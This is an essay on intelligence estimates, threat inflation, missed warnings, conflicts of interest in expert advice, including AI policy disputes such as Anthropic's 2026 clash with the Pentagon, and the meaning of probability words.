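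John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his presidential campaign, saying on television in October 1960 that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association notes in his defence that the agencies later lowered the estimates they had given him. But Kennedy preferred the Air Force's figures to what administration officials told Congress, and Day rejects the common story that Kennedy was kept uninformed until he became president.

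By then better evidence was arriving. The first fully successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September further photographs had convinced every agency but the Air Force that Penkovsky was right.

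In a recording played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blames the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy jokes in reply that he was one of those who spread it.

### Why threat inflation persists

The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force would help justify them. Thielmann sees this as a general problem, because the organisations best able to assess a threat often benefit from alarming conclusions. For example, the government may hire a company to assess a foreign missile defence when that company could later win the contract to defeat it.

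The Cato chapter explains why the public rarely corrects such claims. Military programmes greatly benefit a few agencies and companies but cost each taxpayer little, so only the beneficiaries have much reason to study the subject and argue about it. When a threat fades, they may exaggerate more to protect their budgets. The chapter also considers a more hopeful theory, that rival agencies expose one another's exaggerations. The Army and Navy challenged the Air Force in 1960, but only in secret footnotes that most senators never saw.

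The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann blames threat inflation on a failure of the "marketplace of ideas", the open debate that should expose weak claims. His chapter in Thrall and Cramer's book is about the Iraq War, when President Bush dominated the discussion of Iraqi weapons. This explanation fits the missile gap less well, because President Eisenhower doubted the gap and his critics promoted it. Eisenhower knew how the claim of a bomber gap had been disproved, but he could not answer his critics fully without revealing the U-2 flights.

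The CIA was wrong too, and self-interest does not explain its error. Its analysts had no missile budget to defend and had already disproved the bomber gap. Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that nearly everyone in intelligence believed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first. A dozen missiles would have been useless for a first strike, so at first the analysts were afraid to estimate fewer than 40 or 50. Psychologists would expect this, since people tend to interpret new facts to fit what they already believe.

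Elites cannot frighten the public whenever they like. Mueller (2018) points out that Americans accepted warnings about terrorism but largely ignored warnings about genetically modified food. An explanation of threat inflation therefore has to account for the audience as well as the people raising the alarm.

### The case for the people who raised the alarm

Critics of the 1957 estimate have the benefit of hindsight. If Soviet leaders chose a small force in 1958, as Stoertz's history suggests, no source could have reported that decision in December 1957. A successful missile test and Sputnik were also good reasons to raise an estimate. The case for excusing the error is weaker in 1960, when the agencies had two more years of evidence from slow testing and fruitless searches.

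Critics may also remember overestimates and forget underestimates. Wohlstetter (1974), who had written RAND's best-known warning about SAC's vulnerability, attacked "the myth of invariable U.S. overestimation". He argued that the United States had underestimated later Soviet deployments for much longer than the roughly three years it expected a missile gap. Garthoff found that analysts in the 1950s underestimated Soviet military spending, troop numbers and medium bombers but overestimated submarines and fighters. Cramer (2002), in *National security panics*, found that exaggerated public fear peaked in 1950, 1960 and 1980, so it seems to come in waves. The record therefore gives no simple rule for correcting a new estimate, as Team B's mistake about missile accuracy illustrates.

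Many analysts leaned towards high figures because they thought this was prudent. As Garthoff describes their reasoning, an underestimate could lead to defeat, but an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. He objects that they treated the Soviet threat as fixed and rarely considered that Soviet leaders might respond to American weapons by building more of their own. An analyst can accept the case for insurance without raising the forecast, by giving officials one figure for what is likely and another for what they may want to prepare for.

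### A test for threat inflation

Nobody can consult a perfectly disinterested analyst, but a reader can ask four questions about what people said and knew at the time:

1. What did other informed people, especially those with different interests, conclude from the same evidence?
2. Did the speaker say that the danger was possible or that it was likely, and did the evidence support that word?
3. Did the speaker pass on the doubts and dissents that they knew about?
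4. Did the claim change when new evidence went against it?

A claim that does well on these questions but proves too high is an honest overestimate. One that does badly is probably threat inflation, even if the speaker sincerely believed it. To call it deception, a critic also needs evidence that the speaker knew it was exaggerated. A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, but they do not show that it is wrong, as can be seen from the army and navy figures.

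The December 1957 estimate was mostly an honest overestimate. It described what the Soviet Union could do, and the American agencies broadly agreed on it after two startling Soviet successes. Its weakest point was the figure of 500, if Kaplan is right that this was left over from the bomber gap. The February 1960 estimate also does fairly well, because the agencies had lowered their figures and printed their disagreements, although Kent's note suggests the evidence was too thin to call any number probable.

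The Air Force does much worse on the fourth question. In December 1960 it forecast up to 1,200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1965. By June 1961, satellites had photographed large areas and found few signs of missile bases, but the Air Force had lowered its forecast only to 1,150. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. McNamara may well have been right to call the people responsible patriotic, but they hardly changed their forecast in response to the evidence.

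The Gaither panel did well to disclose how little it knew, and its advice on protecting bombers did not depend on the Soviets having a huge missile force. Its timetable was less defensible, because it implied more precision than the thin evidence supported.

Kennedy's campaign claim of a missile gap was threat inflation, even if he believed it. He said the Soviet Union would be ahead, although the agencies disagreed about how many missiles it would have and the army and navy figures showed no gap. He had argued that if the country had to make a mistake, it should "err on the side of security". That argument could justify buying more missiles than the forecast required, but it did not make a Soviet lead more likely.

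## Warnings that were missed or ignored

Missing a warning is the opposite of threat inflation, because a real danger gets too little attention. This can happen in four ways. Sometimes no expert sees the danger. Sometimes experts see it but do not report it, or someone holds back their report, as Lyman Briggs did when he left the British MAUD reports in his safe. Sometimes officials hear the warning but do not believe it, or believe it but do not act.

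Each failure needs a different remedy. Better spies and sensors help when no expert has seen the danger, but they may do little to persuade an official who has heard the warning and doubts it. An official who believes the forecast may still need convincing that the harm would be serious.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The CIA's *Sputnik* (2017) says the launch stunned the American public and press but not officials. Estimates from the time support this. American intelligence agencies judged in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

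In April 1956 Herbert Scoville, a senior scientist at the agency, wrote to CIA director Allen Dulles that American scientific prestige would suffer serious damage if the Soviet Union launched a satellite first. The National Security Council had made a similar point a year earlier.

President Eisenhower nevertheless chose a navy satellite project that would not be ready before 1958, although the army had offered one that might have been ready a year sooner. He wanted a scientific satellite that would not expose the secrets of military missiles or delay work on them. A peaceful satellite would also help establish the right of one country's spacecraft to pass over another's territory, which future spy satellites would need.

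Eisenhower accepted the CIA's forecast but not its view of the consequences. He was partly right, because Sputnik itself could not hurt anyone. But he misjudged the public reaction, which made it easier for people to believe in a missile gap.

Most members of Congress had no warning of Sputnik. The CIA briefed two congressional committees on Soviet missiles eight times in 1956 and 1957, but its staff later found no record that anyone had mentioned a satellite. A few senior members had heard about the satellite separately. Representative William Minshall of Ohio, who was probably not one of them, accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch".

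The CIA has an interest in calling Sputnik an intelligence success. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) gives more attention to what American intelligence missed. American intelligence had no equipment that could detect launches from Tyuratam, the new Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Officials learned of the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile from a Soviet news agency five days later, and they also learned of Sputnik from a Soviet announcement.

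Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, that an event is likely within a certain period, from tactical warning of its date. Eisenhower had strategic warning of Sputnik for almost two years but no tactical warning. Knowing the date would probably have made little difference by the summer of 1957, because the American satellite was still months from being ready.

Someone at the CIA may have known when the Soviets would launch Sputnik. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence there, recalled years later that by May 1957 her unit expected the launch between 20 September and 4 October. She urged Colonel Jack White, who headed the agency's missile division, to tell policymakers. He refused because the information came from the Soviets, and he did not believe them. Page may be slightly wrong about the timing, since the earliest known report to mention September or October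 is from July. White also had some reason for his distrust. The year before, a leading Soviet satellite scientist had suggested that his country might not be ready in time, and CIA analysts had wondered whether he was trying to slow the Americans down.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Western governments had much less warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the final text left out a British proposal for inspections. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, only months before signing the treaty.

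In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons and that political considerations "would weigh very heavily" against using them first. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, calls this estimate very inaccurate. But she writes that Soviet military leaders had lost interest in these weapons in the late 1960s, until the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov renewed their interest by pointing to new biotechnology. The estimate may have been partly reasonable when the CIA wrote it, but analysts then failed to notice that Soviet policy had changed.

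Analysts looked for the wrong signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Its open-air test site was on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, but analysts who reviewed the evidence in 1965 declined to classify the island as a biological test site, partly because its layout did not resemble American proving grounds. Photographs of other sites were even less useful, because biological weapons laboratories look much like ordinary laboratories from outside and use much of the same equipment.

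The Soviet scientists doing the work knew the most about it, but they could not safely report it. Smithson describes how the programme told new recruits as little as possible. At the next level of secrecy, it told scientists that their research was for defence against an American programme, and they learned only later that it was for attack. Many objected privately but feared the consequences of leaving. They had no free press or independent legislators to turn to.

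### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, write that the first public report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany. As more details emerged, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, signs of the accident that the agencies had held for months without knowing to look for them.

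By March 1980 an interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk compound still had an active biological weapons programme, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but thought the evidence of current production was inadequate. The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

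The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agencies' explanation because their sources were mostly second-hand and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

Wampler and Blanton suggest that the "yellow rain" controversy probably added to Meselson's doubts. The Reagan administration had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin by that name in Southeast Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, found the charge unsubstantiated. He therefore had a reason to distrust the same agencies when they were right about Sverdlovsk.

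Meselson was finally able to take a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team saw tissue samples from people who had died after inhaling anthrax, and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. In 1994 he published the conclusion that the anthrax had come from the compound. His scepticism had supported a false Soviet story for years, but he changed his mind when he could examine the evidence. His team's maps gave the public a much stronger case than the agencies had.

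### What the defectors changed

American agencies became more alarmed during the 1980s. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly concluded that the Soviet Union had developed and produced biological agents. Smithson notes that American reports from the decade linked at least seven military facilities to the programme. Critics thought some of the warnings were exaggerated, but the programme was larger than even those warnings suggested. It included about a dozen military institutes and nearly 40 facilities under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian industry.

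Some officials did not trust these warnings. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, broadly agree that the evidence was weak. They call American intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and that from the 1980s only somewhat better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Some reports are still classified, so the agencies may have known more than historians can show.

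In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a biological weapons program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. His account also disproved the common Western assumption that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

Officials now believed the warning and acted on it. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Soviet records show that he knew about it. Smithson thinks the two governments should have applied more political and economic pressure after their experts visited Soviet sites. But Gorbachev was losing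 control of his country, so it is hard to say whether more pressure would have worked. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme existed.

In 1992 Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States. By his own account, one American scientist who questioned him dismissed his description of the most advanced research as "sheer fantasy". The questioners could not see why anyone would want to make already deadly diseases worse. They began to believe him only after a veteran of the old American biological weapons programme joined them.

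Some of their scepticism was justified, since a warner can be right about the main danger and wrong about parts of it. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much the programme could produce, though visitors to the factories later found very large capacity. Other writers have reported that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for its intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of one.

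### What makes a warning persuasive

*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, rejects the common explanation that warnings of armed conflict fail mainly because officials are unreceptive or lack political will. It treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends on who gives it, what it claims and recommends, and how the recipient sees the source and the problem, so the warner can share the blame when it fails.

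Alibek's case shows how much the source can matter. The American veteran who joined the questioning could recognise what Alibek was describing, and his colleagues trusted him, although he brought no new evidence from Russia. Pasechnik had an advantage over the agencies' earlier estimates because he had run an institute and could answer questions about it.

Scoville told CIA trainees in 1961 that the agency had guessed right about Sputnik but had failed to get its message across, partly because it had so few hard facts. The lack of facts may explain why Colonel White was unmoved, but it does not explain the decision of Eisenhower, who already accepted that a Soviet satellite was likely. To change his mind, the CIA would have had to convince him that coming second would be damaging enough to justify altering the American programme.

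### Why a good warning system raises many false alarms

Suppose a government hears of 1,000 suspected risks, of which 20 are real. Its experts flag 90 per cent of the real risks and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They therefore flag 18 real risks and 98 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of their 116 warnings are correct. The experts are good at their job, but harmless cases outnumber real ones 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms.

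These warnings may still be worth acting on. If acting on a flag costs C and fully averts a harm H whenever the risk is real, acting on every flag costs 116C and saves 18H. This pays when

H > (116 ÷ 18) × C, or about 6.4C.

If action averts only half the harm, the harm must be about 12.9 times the cost.

The experts could raise fewer false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. Suppose they then flag 60 per cent of the real risks and 2 per cent of the others. They raise about 32 flags, of which 38 per cent are right, but they miss eight real risks instead of two. The stricter standard is better for the government unless the harm from a missed risk exceeds about 14 times the cost of acting on a flag, in which case the looser standard is better despite its extra false alarms.

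Officials may find this hard to accept because they see warnings one at a time. If the 116 flags arrive in random order, the first ten have about a one-in-six chance of all being false. An official who loses patience at that point and ignores the rest will miss all 18 real risks the experts found. Preventing a harm can also damage trust, because the warning may then look like another false alarm.

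Officials can limit the damage from false alarms by starting with small steps, such as collecting more evidence, and saving larger responses for risks that still look real. Experts can help by stating in advance how often they expect to be wrong. An official who has been told to expect five false alarms for every real danger has less reason to feel misled when false alarms occur.

### Judging warners by hindsight

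After a disaster, investigators can usually find someone who predicted it. In the example, the experts flagged 18 of the 20 real risks, so an inquiry into any of the 20 would probably find an ignored warning. The officials who ignored it would look negligent, even though it was one of 116 warnings and may have looked no different at the time from the 98 false alarms. Someone who warned about all 1,000 risks would have predicted every disaster, but wouldn't have helped officials decide which risks to act on.

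In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters but whom people in authority had largely ignored. The disasters included the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Clarke and Eddy looked for traits these experts shared, including proven expertise, reliance on data and a strong sense of personal responsibility. They then used those traits to assess people warning of future dangers, including artificial intelligence.

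Clarke and Eddy chose only past cases in which the warner was right, which is a serious weakness. Suppose half of the 18 correct warnings in the example came from experts with these qualities, and so did half of the 98 false alarms. An official who listened only to those experts would hear 9 correct warnings and 49 false ones, and would still be right only 16 per cent of the time. To show that these qualities identify good warnings, Clarke and Eddy would also have needed to study experts who were just as qualified and insistent but wrong, such as Thomas Lanphier, who was wrong about the number of Soviet missile tests.

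## Capture and political pressure

Thomas Lanphier may have been sincere when he accused the CIA of undercounting Soviet missile tests, even though his employer stood to gain from the accusation.

Capture occurs when advice shifts to favour whoever funds, employs or gives access to the adviser, as when a think tank softens a report to keep a grant. It also occurs when an agency depends so heavily on an interested adviser that it can neither check the advice nor do without it. A ministry that can learn how a weapon works only from the company selling it is captured in this way, even if the company never lies.

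Politicisation starts with officials, who bend advice to fit a policy, either by giving orders or by letting analysts see which answer they want. Lobbyists argue openly for an interest, so officials know to be careful. Some experts sincerely believe things that also benefit them. An official may hear the same words in all three cases, so telling these cases apart usually requires evidence about what happened before and after the briefing.

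| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Capture of the adviser | The advice changed after money or access arrived, or left out findings that would hurt the funder |
| Dependence of the agency | Officials could not check the advice and had nobody else to ask |
| Politicisation | The conclusion changed after officials showed a preference, although the evidence had not |
| Lobbying | The speaker openly represented an interest |
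| Sincere belief | The adviser held the view before it paid, and kept it when it became costly |

Edward Teller had pressed for more powerful weapons since the 1940s, long before Livermore needed money for an X-ray laser. Sincere belief explains his optimism about the laser at least as well as his laboratory's need for money does.

### How advice bends without anyone lying

Funders can shape advice just by choosing people who already agree with them. Suppose 30 of 100 experts think a danger is severe, and a funder picks ten advisers from those 30. All ten will say the danger is severe, without anyone changing their mind or being insincere. An official who treats their views as ten independent confirmations will greatly overestimate how many experts in the field agree. The board that commissioned Team B chose its panel on Soviet objectives in a similar way.

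Fear of losing access affects what advisers say once they have been chosen. An expert who expects to need another meeting may leave out the least welcome finding. This is hard to detect because nothing in the briefing shows that a finding was left out.

An adviser's organisation can also gain money from the threat the adviser describes, as the Air Force could when its high missile estimates supported its case for more missiles. People who move between agencies and companies face a similar temptation, since an official may go easy on a future employer. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that 14 large defence contractors had employed 1,718 people in 2019 who had recently been senior or procurement officials at the Pentagon. These moves also bring useful knowledge into government, so banning them would probably leave agencies with fewer people who understand what they are buying.

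### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In March 2021 the commission recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

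Eamon Javers of CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He did not disclose them publicly. A spokesperson said he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any.

The spending recommendation would have helped almost anyone with money in AI, so it is not evidence that Schmidt was promoting a particular company. He had also been urging the Pentagon to use more AI since 2016, before these investments. But he was chairman of Google's parent company at the time, so he had an interest in this advice from the start.

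The commission's membership is probably a bigger concern than any single investment, because several members worked for companies that might sell AI to the government. The commission also held its early meetings in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the law on open meetings.

### Philanthropists, fellows and RAND

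In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. They also feared that the rules the fellows favoured would protect the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

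That December, Bordelon reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had sat on Schmidt's commission and then worked in Biden's White House.

Horizon replied that the host offices, not Horizon or its funders, directed the fellows' work. RAND said its funders did not control its findings. Defenders could also point out that outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and that congressional offices have few technical staff of their own.

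Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, which is good evidence that its concern was sincere. But a sincere funder may still prefer applicants who share its concern. A congressional office that accepts a free expert gives up some control over which kinds of expert it hears from. It would help to compare how fellows with different funders advised on the same bill.

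### Selling the defence

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. It added that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. A month earlier David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, or getting rules written to suit itself.

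Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that the company had supported a California safety law that exempted smaller firms, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. Anthropic's critics had interests too. LeCun's employer, for example, released its own models freely.

A company is often the first to see misuse of its model because it has the records, so officials who ignored companies with a stake in the issue would miss real attacks. But outsiders often cannot check a company's claims. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's announcement lacked the technical details they needed to verify it.

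### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

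In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

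Anthropic's point about reliability is technical advice that tests could check, but its point about surveillance rests largely on a judgement about law and politics, where the company has no special authority. An ordinary adviser could have made both points and left officials to decide. But Anthropic was also the supplier and had written its advice into the contract, so the Pentagon could not reject the advice and still buy Claude on the terms it wanted. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not have "a private veto over lawful operations".

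On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth still required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which suggests how much the department depended on it.

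In a four-page memo, Michael justified the designation by citing the disputed terms, the possibility that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation, and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

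Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, though in her view the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

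The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The other law, passed in 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that good motives were no defence. Anthropic said that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. As Bot Mutiny recounts, the judges answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape each one in training. They found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant something deceptive, not the open enforcement of contract terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree or risk the label.

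The rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out under the 2018 law, even though the other designation is void. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not yet agreed by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would.

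Anthropic's refusal is some evidence of sincerity, since the company told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a public stand can also attract customers and staff, and the government noted that the company's valuation had risen. The dispute may have a larger effect on other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Perhaps they had none, but some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. After the designation, a supplier's silence is weaker evidence that it sees no problem.

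### When officials bend the advice

Michael dated his memo 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision it was meant to support. Lin concluded that officials had chosen the outcome first and found reasons later, but the appeals court thought the Pentagon had ample grounds.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are most likely to pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home, because an agency's support would then help them and its doubts would embarrass them. In 1969, for instance, a draft estimate of Soviet missiles included a paragraph doubting that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first. CIA director Richard Helms cut the paragraph after the defence secretary's office complained that it contradicted the secretary's public position.

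Richard Betts, another political scientist, is less worried about contact between analysts and officials. In *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) he argues that analysts who avoid politics altogether will produce work that nobody uses. In his view, analysts should address the choices officials actually face, but should not change their conclusions to please those officials. He also points out that politicisation can come from below, when analysts let their own views of a policy affect their work.

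In March 2025 President Trump invoked an 18th-century law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, claiming that Venezuela's government directed the gang. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the National Intelligence Estimates, concluded in April that Venezuela's government was probably not directing it, though the FBI partly dissented. In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

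Gabbard's office said that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of working against the administration. If the accusation was true, this was the bias from below that Betts describes. But the case also closely fits Rovner's conditions, since the president had made a public claim and was defending it in court. The New York Times reported emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. A manager may ask analysts to reconsider their work for analytical reasons, but protecting the president is not one of them. The government's explanation would be much stronger if there were complaints about Collins that predated the assessment and showed which judgements he had distorted.

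### Disclosure and the problem of exclusion

Disclosure rules are supposed to let people discount biased advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers were not told of this incentive, and about $24 when they were. The volunteers' guesses rose too, from about $17 to $18, because they did not discount the advice enough. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the volunteers to discount their advice, or because they felt that the warning made exaggeration acceptable.

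Advising a minister differs from guessing the value of coins, because a minister can call a second expert or ask for the data. The experiment still suggests that disclosure does little unless somebody acts on it. The public could have judged Schmidt's commission more easily if it had seen his investments, but the other members would also have needed to know when he should recuse himself.

Stricter rules could keep people with a stake in the outcome off panels, but these are often the people who know most, and in AI much of the knowledge is inside a few companies. US ethics law allows for this by letting an agency waive a panel member's conflict of interest if it needs the person's services enough. An agency can also hear such experts as witnesses and leave the recommendation to others. It then loses little of their knowledge, although it still depends on them to be candid.

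Testing makes officials less dependent on what developers tell them. The Pentagon already evaluates each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Officials who doubted Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons could have used such tests to measure how often Claude made mistakes in simulated combat.

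## Probability words, lost caveats and buried dissent

The meaning of advice can also change without anyone intending it. In March 1951 American analysts wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how often the board had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on what it meant.

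Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the meanings of probability words. Their first chart had eleven grades, but they dropped it because the evidence was rarely good enough for such fine distinctions. Their second had five grades, from "almost certain" at about 93 per cent down to "almost certainly not" at about 7, with "probable" at 75 per cent, give or take 12. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it.

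Kent never persuaded the agencies to adopt the chart in his time. He called people like himself "mathematicians" and his opponents "poets". The poets thought a writer could convey only a general impression. Their one good argument, he admitted, was that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully a writer expressed it. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

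### The American and British scales

American agencies eventually adopted something close to Kent's chart. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the ODNI rules for analysts, gives seven grades of likelihood. A similar British "yardstick" appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Directive 203 | Chance | British yardstick | Chance (approximate) |
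|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
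| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The American and British scales differ most just below 50 per cent. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so an official who reads both countries' reports could wrongly think the allies disagree.

Analysts do not always use the probability scale. A commentator in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, called the seven-grade American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argued that it rarely suits emails and phone calls, which are often the best intelligence work.

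### How readers interpret the words

A scale also does little if readers never look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work by David Budescu and others on climate reports, in which readers opened a linked table of meanings only one time in eight. When Budescu printed the official range next to each word, its average overlap with readers' own ranges rose from 18.5 to 33.6 per cent.

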